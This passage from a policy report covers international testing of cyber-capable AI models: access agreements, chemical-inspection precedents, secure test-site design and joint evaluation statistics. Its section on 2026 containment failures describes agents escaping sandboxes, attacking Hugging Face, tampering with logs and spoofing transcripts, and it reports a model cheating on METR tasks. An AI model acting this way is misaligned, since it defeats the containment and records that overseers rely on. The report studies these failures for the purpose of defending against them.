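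Companies worry that they could be liable if a test damages somebody's computers, and that the test report could later help people who sue them. The second worry became more realistic in November 2026, when California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A contract can settle who pays for damage, and a law could keep test reports out of court. The law should protect only the report and not the company's original records, because otherwise a company could hide evidence of negligence by giving it to the testers.

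Companies also fear that an international body's staff will carry secrets to rivals. Reuters reports that companies and evaluators have discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from serving two companies at once. METR has separated its Anthropic team from the rest of its staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects. But employees are less likely to speak frankly in front of a company observer, and exclusive contracts are awkward when METR is already working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If a company can approve individual testers, it can also exclude the strict ones. Casper and colleagues argue that a company's own employees may be the greater danger, because AI companies regularly try to recruit each other's researchers. The home government may also object to international staff, as the previous section described.

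Testers also have reason to keep their questions secret from developers, because a developer that knows the questions can train the model to pass without fixing the underlying problem. Google DeepMind researchers have described an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", according to MINT Research, and they expect this to matter most for cyber tests and tests by governments.

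### How inspectors enter private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, is the closest precedent for international inspection of private companies. Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Manufacturers use thiodiglycol in inks and dyes, for example, but it is one step away from mustard gas. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, therefore checks what commercial plants do with such chemicals.

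The process starts with declarations. Companies report their plants and annual quantities to their own government, which sends the figures to the OPCW. The convention divides the most sensitive chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin and a few chemicals close to them, and a country may hold no more than a tonne of these for permitted purposes such as research. The rules for the other groups depend on the danger and the amount:

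| Chemicals | Example | Routine inspection possible above | Minimum notice | Normal maximum visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 10 tonnes a year | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used to make plastics | 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Methanol | 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |

(The 10-tonne figure applies to thiodiglycol. A few other Schedule 2 chemicals have lower limits.)

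On a routine inspection, OPCW inspectors tour the production units, compare the plant's records with the declaration and look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. They can take samples and analyse them on site. The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year in the late 2010s, before the pandemic forced it to cut back the programme. Nearly 5,000 plants are open to inspection, so visiting each one once at that rate would take about 20 years. Inspectors visit the riskier plants more often.

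Chemical plants protect their secrets through managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists these limits in its rules for inspections that one member demands of another. Staff may remove confidential papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or let the inspectors choose a sample of buildings instead of entering all of them. They may also limit chemical analysis to whether a listed chemical is present. The OPCW's instruments can run in a mode that reports only matches with listed chemicals, so the inspectors don't learn what else is in a sample. If the host state denies access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern another way.

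The OPCW classifies the information it receives into three grades of sensitivity. Its employees sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave. A state can reject individual inspectors when the OPCW proposes its standing list, but it cannot pick the team for a particular visit. Under the convention, the OPCW itself is not liable if an employee leaks a company's secrets.

American law fills part of that gap. A company can seek compensation from the US government if an inspector's actions cause it to lose property or suffer other damage, and the government must normally keep confidential business information gathered in inspections out of public records. The same law sets the limits on inspections and samples described in the previous section.

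The convention also lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority vote within 12 hours. The accused state must let the inspectors inside the disputed site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection since 1997. A government that did so would have to make a serious accusation and might have to reveal how its spies had found the site. If the inspectors then found nothing, the accused state could claim to be innocent. Members have preferred to ask each other for explanations.

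### What carries over to AI

The American chemical industry helped to write these rules and lobbied for the treaty. It had a commercial reason to, because countries outside the treaty would lose trade in some chemicals. AI companies would be more willing to accept inspectors if they lost customers by refusing, for example because banks or governments would buy only tested models.

Several of these methods would also work well for AI models. The company with the cyber model could declare it to the US government, which would inform the international institution. The company could hide the model's architecture, as a chemical plant covers its equipment, if it could show in another way that the tested model was the one on sale. Testers could use software that gave them only a score, similar to the OPCW's restricted instruments. A standing list of testers, with objections settled in advance, would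 be better than having OpenAI approve each team.

A chemical inspector looks for known substances and may need only a day or so, whereas AI testers need weeks and the company's cooperation to look for abilities that nobody may have described yet. Trade secrets are also easier to protect during a chemical inspection. A plant can usually prove that it isn't making sarin without revealing how it makes its pesticides, but an AI company may be unable to explain a model's dangerous behaviour without describing how it trained the model.

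The record of challenge inspections suggests that an AI agreement should not rely on an emergency power that requires one government to accuse another. It would be better to trigger deeper access automatically, for instance after a model escapes its test environment or performs far above a declared result.

### Clauses for an access agreement

An agreement between the institution and the company should settle the following points before the first model arrives:

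- The company identifies the exact version under test by a digital fingerprint and reports any change before or after release.
- Testers get queries without model protections, the written reasoning and a way to retrain a copy. The agreement names the findings or incidents that entitle them to use the weights or work inside the company.
- The test period starts when the testers confirm that their access works. Days lost to faults on the company's side are added at the end.
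- The company supplies enough computing power and an engineer who answers questions within one working day.
- Testers can read incident records and internal test results, and interview employees in private. The company may not punish anyone for answering.
- The company can object to names on a standing list of testers, with reasons, but cannot choose the team for its own model.
- A closed list defines what the company may withhold. For each item, it must offer another way to answer the testers' question.
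- The company has a few days to request redactions and no veto over findings. The public version says where redactions weakened the evidence, and named officials receive the full version.
- Testers report dangerous flaws to the company first and publish after a fixed period, whether or not the company has repaired them.
- The institution, not the company, pays the testers. They have no other significant business with the company and wait for an agreed period before joining a competitor.
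- The agreement states who pays if a test causes damage or a tester leaks a secret, and how far courts may use the report.
- A neutral person decides disputes about access within two days. If the company ends the test early, the institution publishes that fact and issues no certificate.

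## Setting up a place where dangerous models can be tested safely

An access agreement sets out what testers may do with the cyber model, but they also need somewhere to run it. To find out whether it can break into a bank, they have to let it attack copies of banking software for days with the model's safeguards switched off. During that time, someone could steal the weights, the model could attack computers outside the test, or secret test material could leak. Models from several companies attacked outside computers during tests in 2026, and those cases are the best available evidence for designing a safer site.

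### The containment failures of 2026

Testers normally run AI agents in a sandbox, a computing environment that limits what the agents can do and reach. In July 2026 OpenAI was using sandboxes without internet access for a test called ExploitGym, in which agents try to turn 898 real software flaws into working attacks. Some agents reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, looking for ways to pass the test. According to noze's summary of METR's findings, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised board and about 700 joined the attack.

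Several barriers were missing, as OpenAI explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

- **Isolation.** The sandboxes shared an internal service that supplied software packages, and this service was connected to the internet.
- **Monitoring.** OpenAI had software that read agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. The current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.
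- **A rule for stopping.** One team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. In early July the security team repaired the shared service and tests resumed, because the managers in charge did not know about the board.

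The records were also unreliable. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents tried to tamper with logs, and noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. A site therefore needs to store its logs where the model cannot change them.

The choice of tasks made matters worse. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Testers could remove tasks that may be impossible, limit how long an agent works on a task, or let agents report that they are stuck.

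The agents also lacked the protections that OpenAI puts around its products. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its standard ChatGPT set-up could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test. But testers have to switch protections off to learn what a thief could do with stolen weights. Tests without protections reveal the most about the danger, so the site has to be most secure while they are running.

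Simpler mistakes caused other incidents. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real companies because a testing partner had mistakenly left its environment connected to the internet. Two of the companies learned of the break-in from Anthropic, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). Meta confirmed in August that its Muse Spark model had entered another company's systems after a similar error. The Anthropic and Meta tests began without a check that the environment was offline. Google has confirmed that a Gemini model hacked three companies during a cyber test (Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn*).

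An escape can also spoil a test without harming anyone. Kimi K3 got past the limits of an environment based on the British institute's testing framework and copied answers from GitHub, a public website for sharing software.

AISI has measured how often agents misuse internet access that testers deliberately give them. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 such runs, or about one run in 12. At the same rate, a campaign of 10,000 attempts would include about 820 with unsanctioned actions, far too many for people to catch one by one. The rate would probably differ for other models and tasks.

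### The scientists' letter and the case for an air gap

On 13 October 2026 several hundred scientists published an open letter about these failures. dpa-AFX counted 463 signatories from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and a later count reached 499. They made three recommendations:

- Organisations that develop, deploy or test cyber-capable models should adopt strong containment immediately, and at first keep these models behind an air gap by default.
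- An international body should set standards for containing models that need more outside access than an air gap allows.
- Organisations should report containment failures to this body, which would keep a register of them. The reports should eventually become public.

A small staff could begin the work without access to anyone's model weights, because the signatories did not ask the body to test models or run a site. The body's register would help the designers of test sites, who now depend on what each company chooses to publish. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already discussed a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models with other G7 governments. But the European commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Reuters a few days before the letter that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems.

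Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. According to CNA, he has argued that the incidents were mainly engineering failures and not signs of an existential risk. The Anthropic and Meta cases support his view, since somebody had left a connection open. Jason Keirstead, a security executive, similarly criticized OpenAI, telling The Stack that the agents' access to the shared software service was "entirely unnecessary".

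Better engineering might not have been enough in OpenAI's case. The company had tested its sandbox, but the agents found and combined flaws nobody knew about. A more capable model may find flaws in the repaired version too. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* predicts that robust containment will take years, while AI capabilities advance much faster. Even a designer who accepts LeCun's diagnosis can plan for a model that looks for ways out, because the site needs reliable barriers either way.

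An air gap makes some tests less realistic. Attackers look up software flaws, download tools and rent servers, so a model tested without internet access may do worse than it would if a criminal used it online. Testers can copy software libraries and manuals into the site and build imitation company networks, but this takes time. A model may also detect that the network is artificial and behave differently. However, an air gap would have stopped Kimi K3 from looking up the answers.

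A reasonable compromise is to start testing every model behind the air gap. If a question can only be answered online, testers could allow connections to a short list of addresses, record all the traffic and have someone watching who can cut the link. The letter's approach would be to weigh such permissions against how hard the model's behaviour is to predict. For a test of whether the cyber model can take over a corporate network, an imitation network is probably realistic enough.

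### Three places to run the tests

The first option is a physical site to which developers bring their models. Developers already do this for research, though not for international testing. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* describes how Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, runs OpenAI models on its own supercomputer. The second option is a digital enclave, a closed group of servers, often in the developer's data centre, that testers operate from elsewhere through an encrypted link. The third is a secure room on the developer's premises, to which testers travel. The METR and Redwood Research staff who investigated the July attack worked at OpenAI's offices under a similar arrangement.

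| Danger | Physical site | Digital enclave | Secure room at the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Somebody steals the weights** | An extra copy exists, in transit and at the site | No extra copy leaves the developer, but an attacker could use the testers' link | No extra copy and no outside link, but visitors are inside the building |
| **The model attacks outside systems** | A full air gap is possible | The testers' link has to stay open | Safe only if the room's computers are separate from the company's network |
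| **Test material leaks** | The institution controls the computers | The developer or a cloud company controls them | The developer controls the computers and the building |

A physical site protects test material best. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 new chemistry questions that its makers held back so that no model would have seen them before. Cyber tests can be even more sensitive, because some may contain software flaws that companies have not yet fixed.

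The site's main disadvantage is the extra copy of the weights. The American research organisation RAND (2024) lists less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways thieves could obtain weights. If the site were abroad, the company might also need an export licence, and getting one could take up much of the 30 days.

An enclave is the quickest to use and can serve testers in several countries at once. It suits questions about the version of a model on sale, such as whether ordinary customers can get past its protections. It is less suitable for attack tests run without those protections, because the model could escape through the testers' connection.

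For the cyber model, the best choice is probably a secure room with a computer that belongs to the institution. The company would load the weights, the testers would load their tasks, and the computer would stay offline and in the building until both sides had watched its storage being wiped or destroyed. This would make it hard for either side to take the other's secrets. The testers would also need to know that the company had loaded the right model, and the company would need to know that the computer contained no hidden copying program. Attested computation, which produces signed evidence of what a computer ran, can help with both.

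### Building the site, in order

The designers first need a threat model, which sets out the losses they cannot accept and who might cause them. Steve Comer of RAND and the consultant William Young tried this in *Applying STPA* (2026) for an AI data centre facing attack by a foreign state. They used a hazard analysis method that derives plans from security goals and assumptions, and found that they needed help from subject specialists to refine the analysis accurately.

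An international site would need to guard against false test results as well as the three dangers above. The possible attackers are outside hackers, employees, the intelligence services of member states and the model itself. RAND's 2024 framework covers only theft of the weights, so the model could still escape from a site that followed it perfectly. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations, which is a reason to choose the host state carefully.

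After interviewing 32 experts, RAND identified 38 ways to steal model weights and defined five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the last.

| Level | Attacks the site should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| 2 | Opportunistic attacks by professional hackers |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking services |
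| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The site should be at least as secure as the developers, or thieves will target it instead. It should aim for Level 5, because unreleased models from several companies would be a priority for any large intelligence service. Level 5 includes protection against physical attack, insiders and tampered equipment as well as hacking.

Standards for such buildings are still at an early stage. For a workshop in July 2026, NIST (2026) scheduled talks on a Level 3 standard, a Level 5 standard and a framework from CAISI. The same month, it published a first draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). Final standards could be years away, but an institution that built without them would risk an expensive rebuild, since walls, power supplies and chips are hard to change later.

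A test site may be easier to secure than a commercial data centre. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes Level 5 sites that run finished models but do not train them, and concludes that they can be built now with proven technology. These sites would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted entry, which would be impractical for a company serving millions of customers. A test site could accept limited connections and restricted entry quite easily. Fixed software would be more awkward, because testers write new tools as they learn how a model behaves. The plan has not yet been tried in practice, and RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next steps.

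**Network design.** OpenAI now intends that breaking into any one program or service should not be enough to reach the internet. At a test site, this means no computer should connect to both the model and the outside world. Staff can bring in tools through a data diode, a device that lets data travel only one way. A second diode can send results out, and a third can carry logs to a recorder that the model cannot reach. Each agent should have its own closed environment unless the test is about cooperation between agents.

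An air gap can still fail. CSIS notes that the isolated networks for American nuclear weapons are not immune to cyberattack, and RAND includes digital access to such networks among the 38 ways it lists to steal model weights. Someone may plug in an infected drive or a cable with a hidden transmitter. Outside specialists should therefore try to break the isolation before the first test and again whenever the isolation changes.

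The operators also need a written rule for stopping a test. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Because no customers depend on a shared site, it could be stricter and cut the power automatically if a model contacts an outside address. The person who can restart the test should not be the one responsible for meeting the 30-day deadline.

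**Staff vetting.** RAND's experts disagreed about many threats but generally agreed that insiders were a serious one. Staff could be bribed or blackmailed, or a foreign intelligence service could place its own candidate in a job. International recruitment makes this harder to prevent because no government can check every applicant's past, and some applicants' own governments may be the source of the threat.

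Model weights and training methods need different precautions. Nobody can memorise a weights file of a terabyte (1,000 GB) or more, as IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes, so guards can concentrate on storage devices and network links. A new training method may leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). The site could require two people from different countries for any task that involves the weights, ban personal devices, and keep details of the training method from staff who only run tests.

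*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) uses Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the deadliest viruses, as a model for operating and governing a joint AI laboratory. These laboratories have long experience with dangerous material and foreign visitors, and their entry rules and emergency drills would transfer well. But an AI model, unlike a virus, could search for flaws in the security meant to contain it.

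When the test ends, the site should delete the weights, any retrained copies and temporary files. The easiest way is to encrypt everything from the start and then destroy the key, which ideally only the company can supply. The site can also shred the drives while company staff watch.

None of this proves that nobody copied the model earlier, so the company would have to rely on the entry checks, the network records and the limits on outgoing data. The institution should keep the test records and the model's digital fingerprint so that it can recognise the same version if it needs to retest the model after an incident.

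### How many computers the site needs

A trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) take up 1,000 GB if each is stored in one byte. Nvidia's H200, a widely used AI chip, has 141 GB of memory, so a machine with eight of them has:

8 × 141 GB = 1,128 GB

The cyber model would fit if it were this size, with 128 GB left for working memory. This is tight, because each task needs its own working memory and long attack tasks use a lot. A model stored at two bytes per parameter would need at least two machines.

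Retraining a copy takes much more memory. The usual method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 16,000 GB for this model, which means 15 machines. Methods that train only a small addition to the model can fit on a few machines. A site that can run only these smaller methods should record this on the certificate, since its tests might miss a skill that full retraining would restore.

The size of the test depends on the number of tasks and attempts. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the testers set 1,000 tasks, allow ten attempts at each and use a million tokens per attempt:

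1,000 × 10 × 1,000,000 = 10 billion tokens

At $20 per million tokens, this would cost $200,000. To finish in 20 days, the site would have to process about 5,800 tokens per second. If each machine could handle 1,000 per second, the site would need six. Actual speeds vary a lot, so the testers should measure the model's speed before they promise a completion date.

These figures also help to set the speed of the outgoing link. Ten billion tokens make about 40 GB of text. At 200,000 bits per second, sending the complete record out of the site would take about 19 days, while sending the weights would take 463. Even if thieves compressed the weights to half their size, sending them would take more than seven months. The limit would not stop someone from carrying out a drive, and it would do little to prevent the theft of small files, such as attack tools the model has written.

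### What the site would cost

There seems to be no public budget for a Level 5 AI test site, but the costs of other laboratories give a rough idea of how much the building and equipment might cost.

| Place | Purpose | Cost to build or set up |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW chemistry centre, near The Hague | Sample analysis, research and training | About €34 million |
| IAEA safeguards laboratories, Seibersdorf | Analysis of nuclear samples; modernisation finished in the 2010s | About €80 million |
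| Scaling Inference Lab, Harlow, England | Shared testbed for AI hardware | £50 million, plus more than £20 million |
| National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility, Kansas | Research on dangerous animal diseases | About $1.25 billion |

The Harlow laboratory is the closest match in equipment. It will start with at least five groups of AI machines and build new ones every six months, according to its host, Kao Data (2026). But it is meant for start-ups trying out new hardware, and its budget does not include protection against foreign intelligence services. The Kansas laboratory shows how expensive containment can become, although much of its cost comes from handling live animals and infected air. An international AI site might therefore cost tens of millions of dollars if it rented space in an existing secure building, and several hundred million if it built a new one to Level 5.

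Salaries and equipment upgrades would be recurring costs. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* reports that the American centre CAISI, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Forty campaigns at $200,000 each would cost $8 million, most of CAISI's annual budget, not counting pay for the people who design the tests and read the results. If 20 states split the British institute's budget of roughly $80 million equally, each would pay $4 million a year.

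### Putting the most valuable targets in one place

A shared site could hold unreleased models from several rival companies, the secret tests, and a list of the flaws the models had found. One successful break-in might expose all of them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes an "unprecedented concentration of value" in the data centres that train frontier models, and a shared site would combine the assets of several companies.

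A testing site could be physically attacked as well as robbed. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports that Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and that debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. CSIS also worries that a state could mistake commercial spying at an American nuclear laboratory for an attack on its weapons programme and retaliate. An AI site inside a military base would carry the same risk, which is a reason to prefer a civilian building.

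Supporters of a shared site can reply that keeping models in one place does not by itself increase the expected loss. If five sites hold one model each, and thieves have a 2 per cent chance of breaking into each site in a year, the expected loss is 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 models a year. If one site holds all five models and has the same 2 per cent chance of a break-in, the expected loss is still 0.1, though thefts would be fewer and larger. The shared site would lose fewer models on average if pooled money bought stronger security, but more if the richer target attracted better attackers.

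The calculation leaves out the copies of models that developers keep. A shared site adds to those copies, so it always increases the risk of theft somewhat, however well its staff protect it. Testing on the developer's premises avoids this increase but depends on security that the institution does not control.

A site can reduce the concentration by holding one model at a time. If it tested six models a year for 30 days each and deleted each one before the next arrived, a thief could steal at most one set of weights in a single break-in. However, developers who wanted to launch in the same month would have to queue, and the site would be empty for half the year. National institutes could also keep their own secret tests and bring them only when needed, so the site would have no permanent collection to steal.

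For the first few years, the institution would do better to take a few sealed machines of its own to developers than to build a central laboratory. It would learn how much computing power its tests need and where its containment fails, while keeping the number of extra model copies small. A permanent site would become worthwhile if developers' premises proved insecure, or if enough companies and governments wanted tests on neutral ground to justify creating another target for attackers.

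## Running joint tests whose results other states can trust

A secure room can contain the cyber model, but a government with nobody in the room still has to decide whether to believe the score. The best evidence is a matching result from a second team that ran the same test separately. Institutes from friendly countries have practised this since 2024. Rivals who will not show each other their models or tests need a different method, which for AI is still at the prototype stage.

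### The procedure, in order

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the guide the network of institutes completed in July, describes most of the steps a single evaluator would take. It covers automatically graded tests of what a model can do, but not tests of agents, tests of model protections or the interpretation of results. AISI expects the network to work on agents next. A joint test of the cyber model would need further rules, mainly for comparing results and deciding what to do when they differ.

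1. Agree the question. "Is the model dangerous?" is too vague to test. A usable question is whether the model, once inside an undefended corporate network, can take over the whole of it without human help.
2. Choose the tasks. If every model solves a task, or none does, the task cannot distinguish between them. A developer's training data may contain the answers to public tasks, so at least some tasks should be secret.
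3. Fix the elicitation effort. The institutes agree on the tools, the number of tokens and the time they will spend improving their prompts. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using two to five tasks for exploration, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning the set-up and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. Nobody looks at the final tasks during tuning, because a set-up adjusted to fit them would produce an inflated score.
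4. Fix the scoring rule, including what happens if the model cheats, refuses or runs into a software fault.
5. Register the plan. The institutes approve the experiments and a draft report before they receive the model.
6. Run the test independently. Each institute begins with a small trial, keeps full transcripts, and records the version of the model, the code and every setting. It deposits its result before it sees anyone else's.
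7. Compare the results. If they differ, the institutes exchange code and transcripts and look for the cause.
8. Publish agreement and dissent. The report gives each institute's original figure, any correction with the reason for it, and the disagreements that remain. If the institutes published only a figure they all accepted, they would be tempted to keep adjusting their methods until the numbers matched.

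The scoring rule can affect a test's result more than the choice of model does. Suppose a model succeeds in 30 per cent of its attempts at a task. Its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. An institute that reports the average would publish 30 per cent, and one that counts any success in ten would publish 97 per cent. The higher figure is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the lower one if the first failure sets off an alarm.

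The institutes should also run the whole procedure on an older public model before the cyber model arrives. If their results differ on the old model, they can fix the problem without using up any of the 30 days.

### What the joint exercises found

The network has published reports on three joint exercises, and two of its members ran another by themselves.

| Exercise | Who ran the tests | Models | Material |
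|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, late 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks |
| Languages, 2025 | Singapore, with separate runs by Australia and Japan | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Over 6,000 translated prompts |
| Agents, 2025 | Singapore, France and South Korea (fraud and data leaks); Britain, the EU and Australia (cyber) | Unnamed, some open-weight and some closed | About 1,500 tasks on fraud and leaks; two cyber benchmarks |
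| Office data, 2026 | Singapore, South Korea | Three unnamed models | 12 routine office, customer-service and personal tasks |

In the pilot, the three institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics problems, and their scores differed by more than five percentage points. After comparing code and transcripts, the teams found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's working and extracted its final answers differently. Once corrected, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 per cent to 96.2, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* also describes a gap on a reading test where both scores were correct, but the teams had put different amounts of effort into eliciting the model's abilities. The British team used basic instructions and got 73.3, while the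 American team spent more time on its prompts and got 82.7.

The languages exercise tested whether models' protections worked as well in other languages as in English. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that the protections were slightly weaker in most other languages, generally within 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. In Telugu, Malay and several other languages, a model might open with a warning but then supply part of the harmful instructions. Native speakers also found that literal translations made poor test prompts. These findings are good reasons to involve many countries, but they come from a single run per language, and most languages had few reviewers.

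Agents did much worse than chatbots. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, agents behaved safely in about 40 per cent of the English tasks, whereas the highest pass rates in the earlier exercise on conversations reached about 99 per cent. The tasks and models were different, so the comparison is rough. Two AI models graded the agents' work and disagreed with human graders in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases. The AI graders were too lenient in most languages.

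In the cyber part of the exercise, doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt produced almost no extra successes. But in 2026 the British institute let newer models use up to 100 million tokens in simulated attacks on company networks, and the models' results kept improving up to that limit. A joint standard that fixed the limit at 2.5 million would now badly underestimate the best models, so the institutes need to revise the agreed limit for each generation of models.

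*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the agents exercise and contradicts the British summary on one point. The summary names Model F as the one that did worse when testers raised the randomness of its answers, while the full report describes Model E as more sensitive to that change. This is probably a slip, but outsiders cannot settle it by repeating the test, because the network has not said which models these were. Anonymity makes it easier for institutes to publish without a dispute with a developer, but it would be useless for the cyber model, since other governments need to know which product the result is about.

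The 2026 exercise is the best test so far of whether two laboratories can reproduce each other's work. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe how South Korea and Singapore agreed on the scenarios and the scoring criteria but built their test environments separately. Each institute ran each of the three models ten times on every scenario. On the six scenarios that Singapore had designed, Model B's results were as follows:

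| | Singapore's environment | South Korea's environment |
|---|---|---|
| Did the task fully correctly | 35 of 60 runs (58.3%) | 21 of 60 (35.0%) |
| Handled data fully safely | 60 of 60 (100%) | 59 of 60 (98.3%) |
| Both | 35 of 60 (58.3%) | 21 of 60 (35.0%) |

The institutes' results matched almost perfectly on safety but differed widely on competence. If the environments made no difference and the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap in competence this large less than 2 per cent of the time. Runs of the same scenario are not fully independent, so the true figure is somewhat higher, but the environments probably did affect the result. A combined score would have hidden the agreement on safety, so a joint certificate should report each measure separately.

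Baek and colleagues also had more success with an AI grader. They gave it narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether any email contained a password. A human check of a sample found that it had answered 99.3 per cent of the questions correctly in Singapore's runs and 95.6 per cent in South Korea's.

The United States helped lead the pilot but is not listed as a participant in the languages and agents exercises. It is still active in the network. CAISI (2026) hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025 and promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in their discussions. The American and British institutes also tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, as described above. But the network's exercises are weak evidence that its members could jointly test an unreleased American model, because the only models the members named had open weights.

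### When ten attempts are too few

Two laboratories can follow the same procedure and still get different results by chance. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that one version of the Anthropic model finished the institute's 32-step simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version finished it in 6 of 10.

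The success rate seems to have doubled, but ten attempts say little about the true rate. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the 95 per cent Wilson interval. If *p* is the observed success rate and *n* the number of attempts, the interval is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

The 95 per cent confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 runs from about 11 to 60 per cent, and for 6 in 10 from about 31 to 83 per cent. A true rate of 45 per cent would fit both results. Even if the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, their scores would differ by at least three in about 37 per cent of comparisons.

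Suppose that the American institute had got 3 out of 10 for the cyber model and the British institute 6 out of 10. The difference would not show that the Americans had played down the danger, though a newspaper might report that they had.

Each laboratory would need about 42 attempts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between rates of 30 and 60 per cent. At 100 million tokens per attempt and the $20 per million tokens assumed earlier, this would cost each laboratory $84,000, which is affordable for one important task but not for dozens.

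Seah and colleagues found that running ten attempts per task instead of five hardly reduced the uncertainty on their benchmarks. This is consistent with the calculation above. One of their benchmarks had 79 tasks, so chance differences on individual tasks largely cancelled out in the average. The simulated network is a single long task, so there are no other tasks to average over.

Testers can also get more information from each attempt by counting the steps completed, not just recording whether the model finished. An attempt that stops at step 31 is very different from one that stops at step 2. They can look at other tasks as well. The later version of Mythos Preview finished a second simulated attack, on an industrial network, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version had never finished it. This is further evidence, beyond the difference between three successes and six on the first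 attack, that the later version may well be better.

### How the scoring rule changes the answer

METR measures AI agents by their time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. The model cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, as METR (2026) reports. METR then had three ways to calculate the result:

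| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

The middle figure had a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed the data for several long tasks. R&D World quotes METR's conclusion that none of the figures was a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 under the usual rule. Counting cheating as success gave an estimate that Sol could complete tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

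A government that wanted the model on sale could quote 11 hours, and a rival that wanted to delay it could quote 270. More attempts would not resolve the dispute, because the two figures measure different things. A model that finds the answer key instead of solving the problem has not shown the skill the task was meant to measure, but if it broke into the test system to get the key, it may have shown a more dangerous skill. For the cyber model, testers should probably count cheating as failure on the task and report it separately as an incident.

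OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post because the company had shared sensitive information with METR for the evaluation. Readers still learned about the cheating, though they had to trust that OpenAI had not removed anything important.

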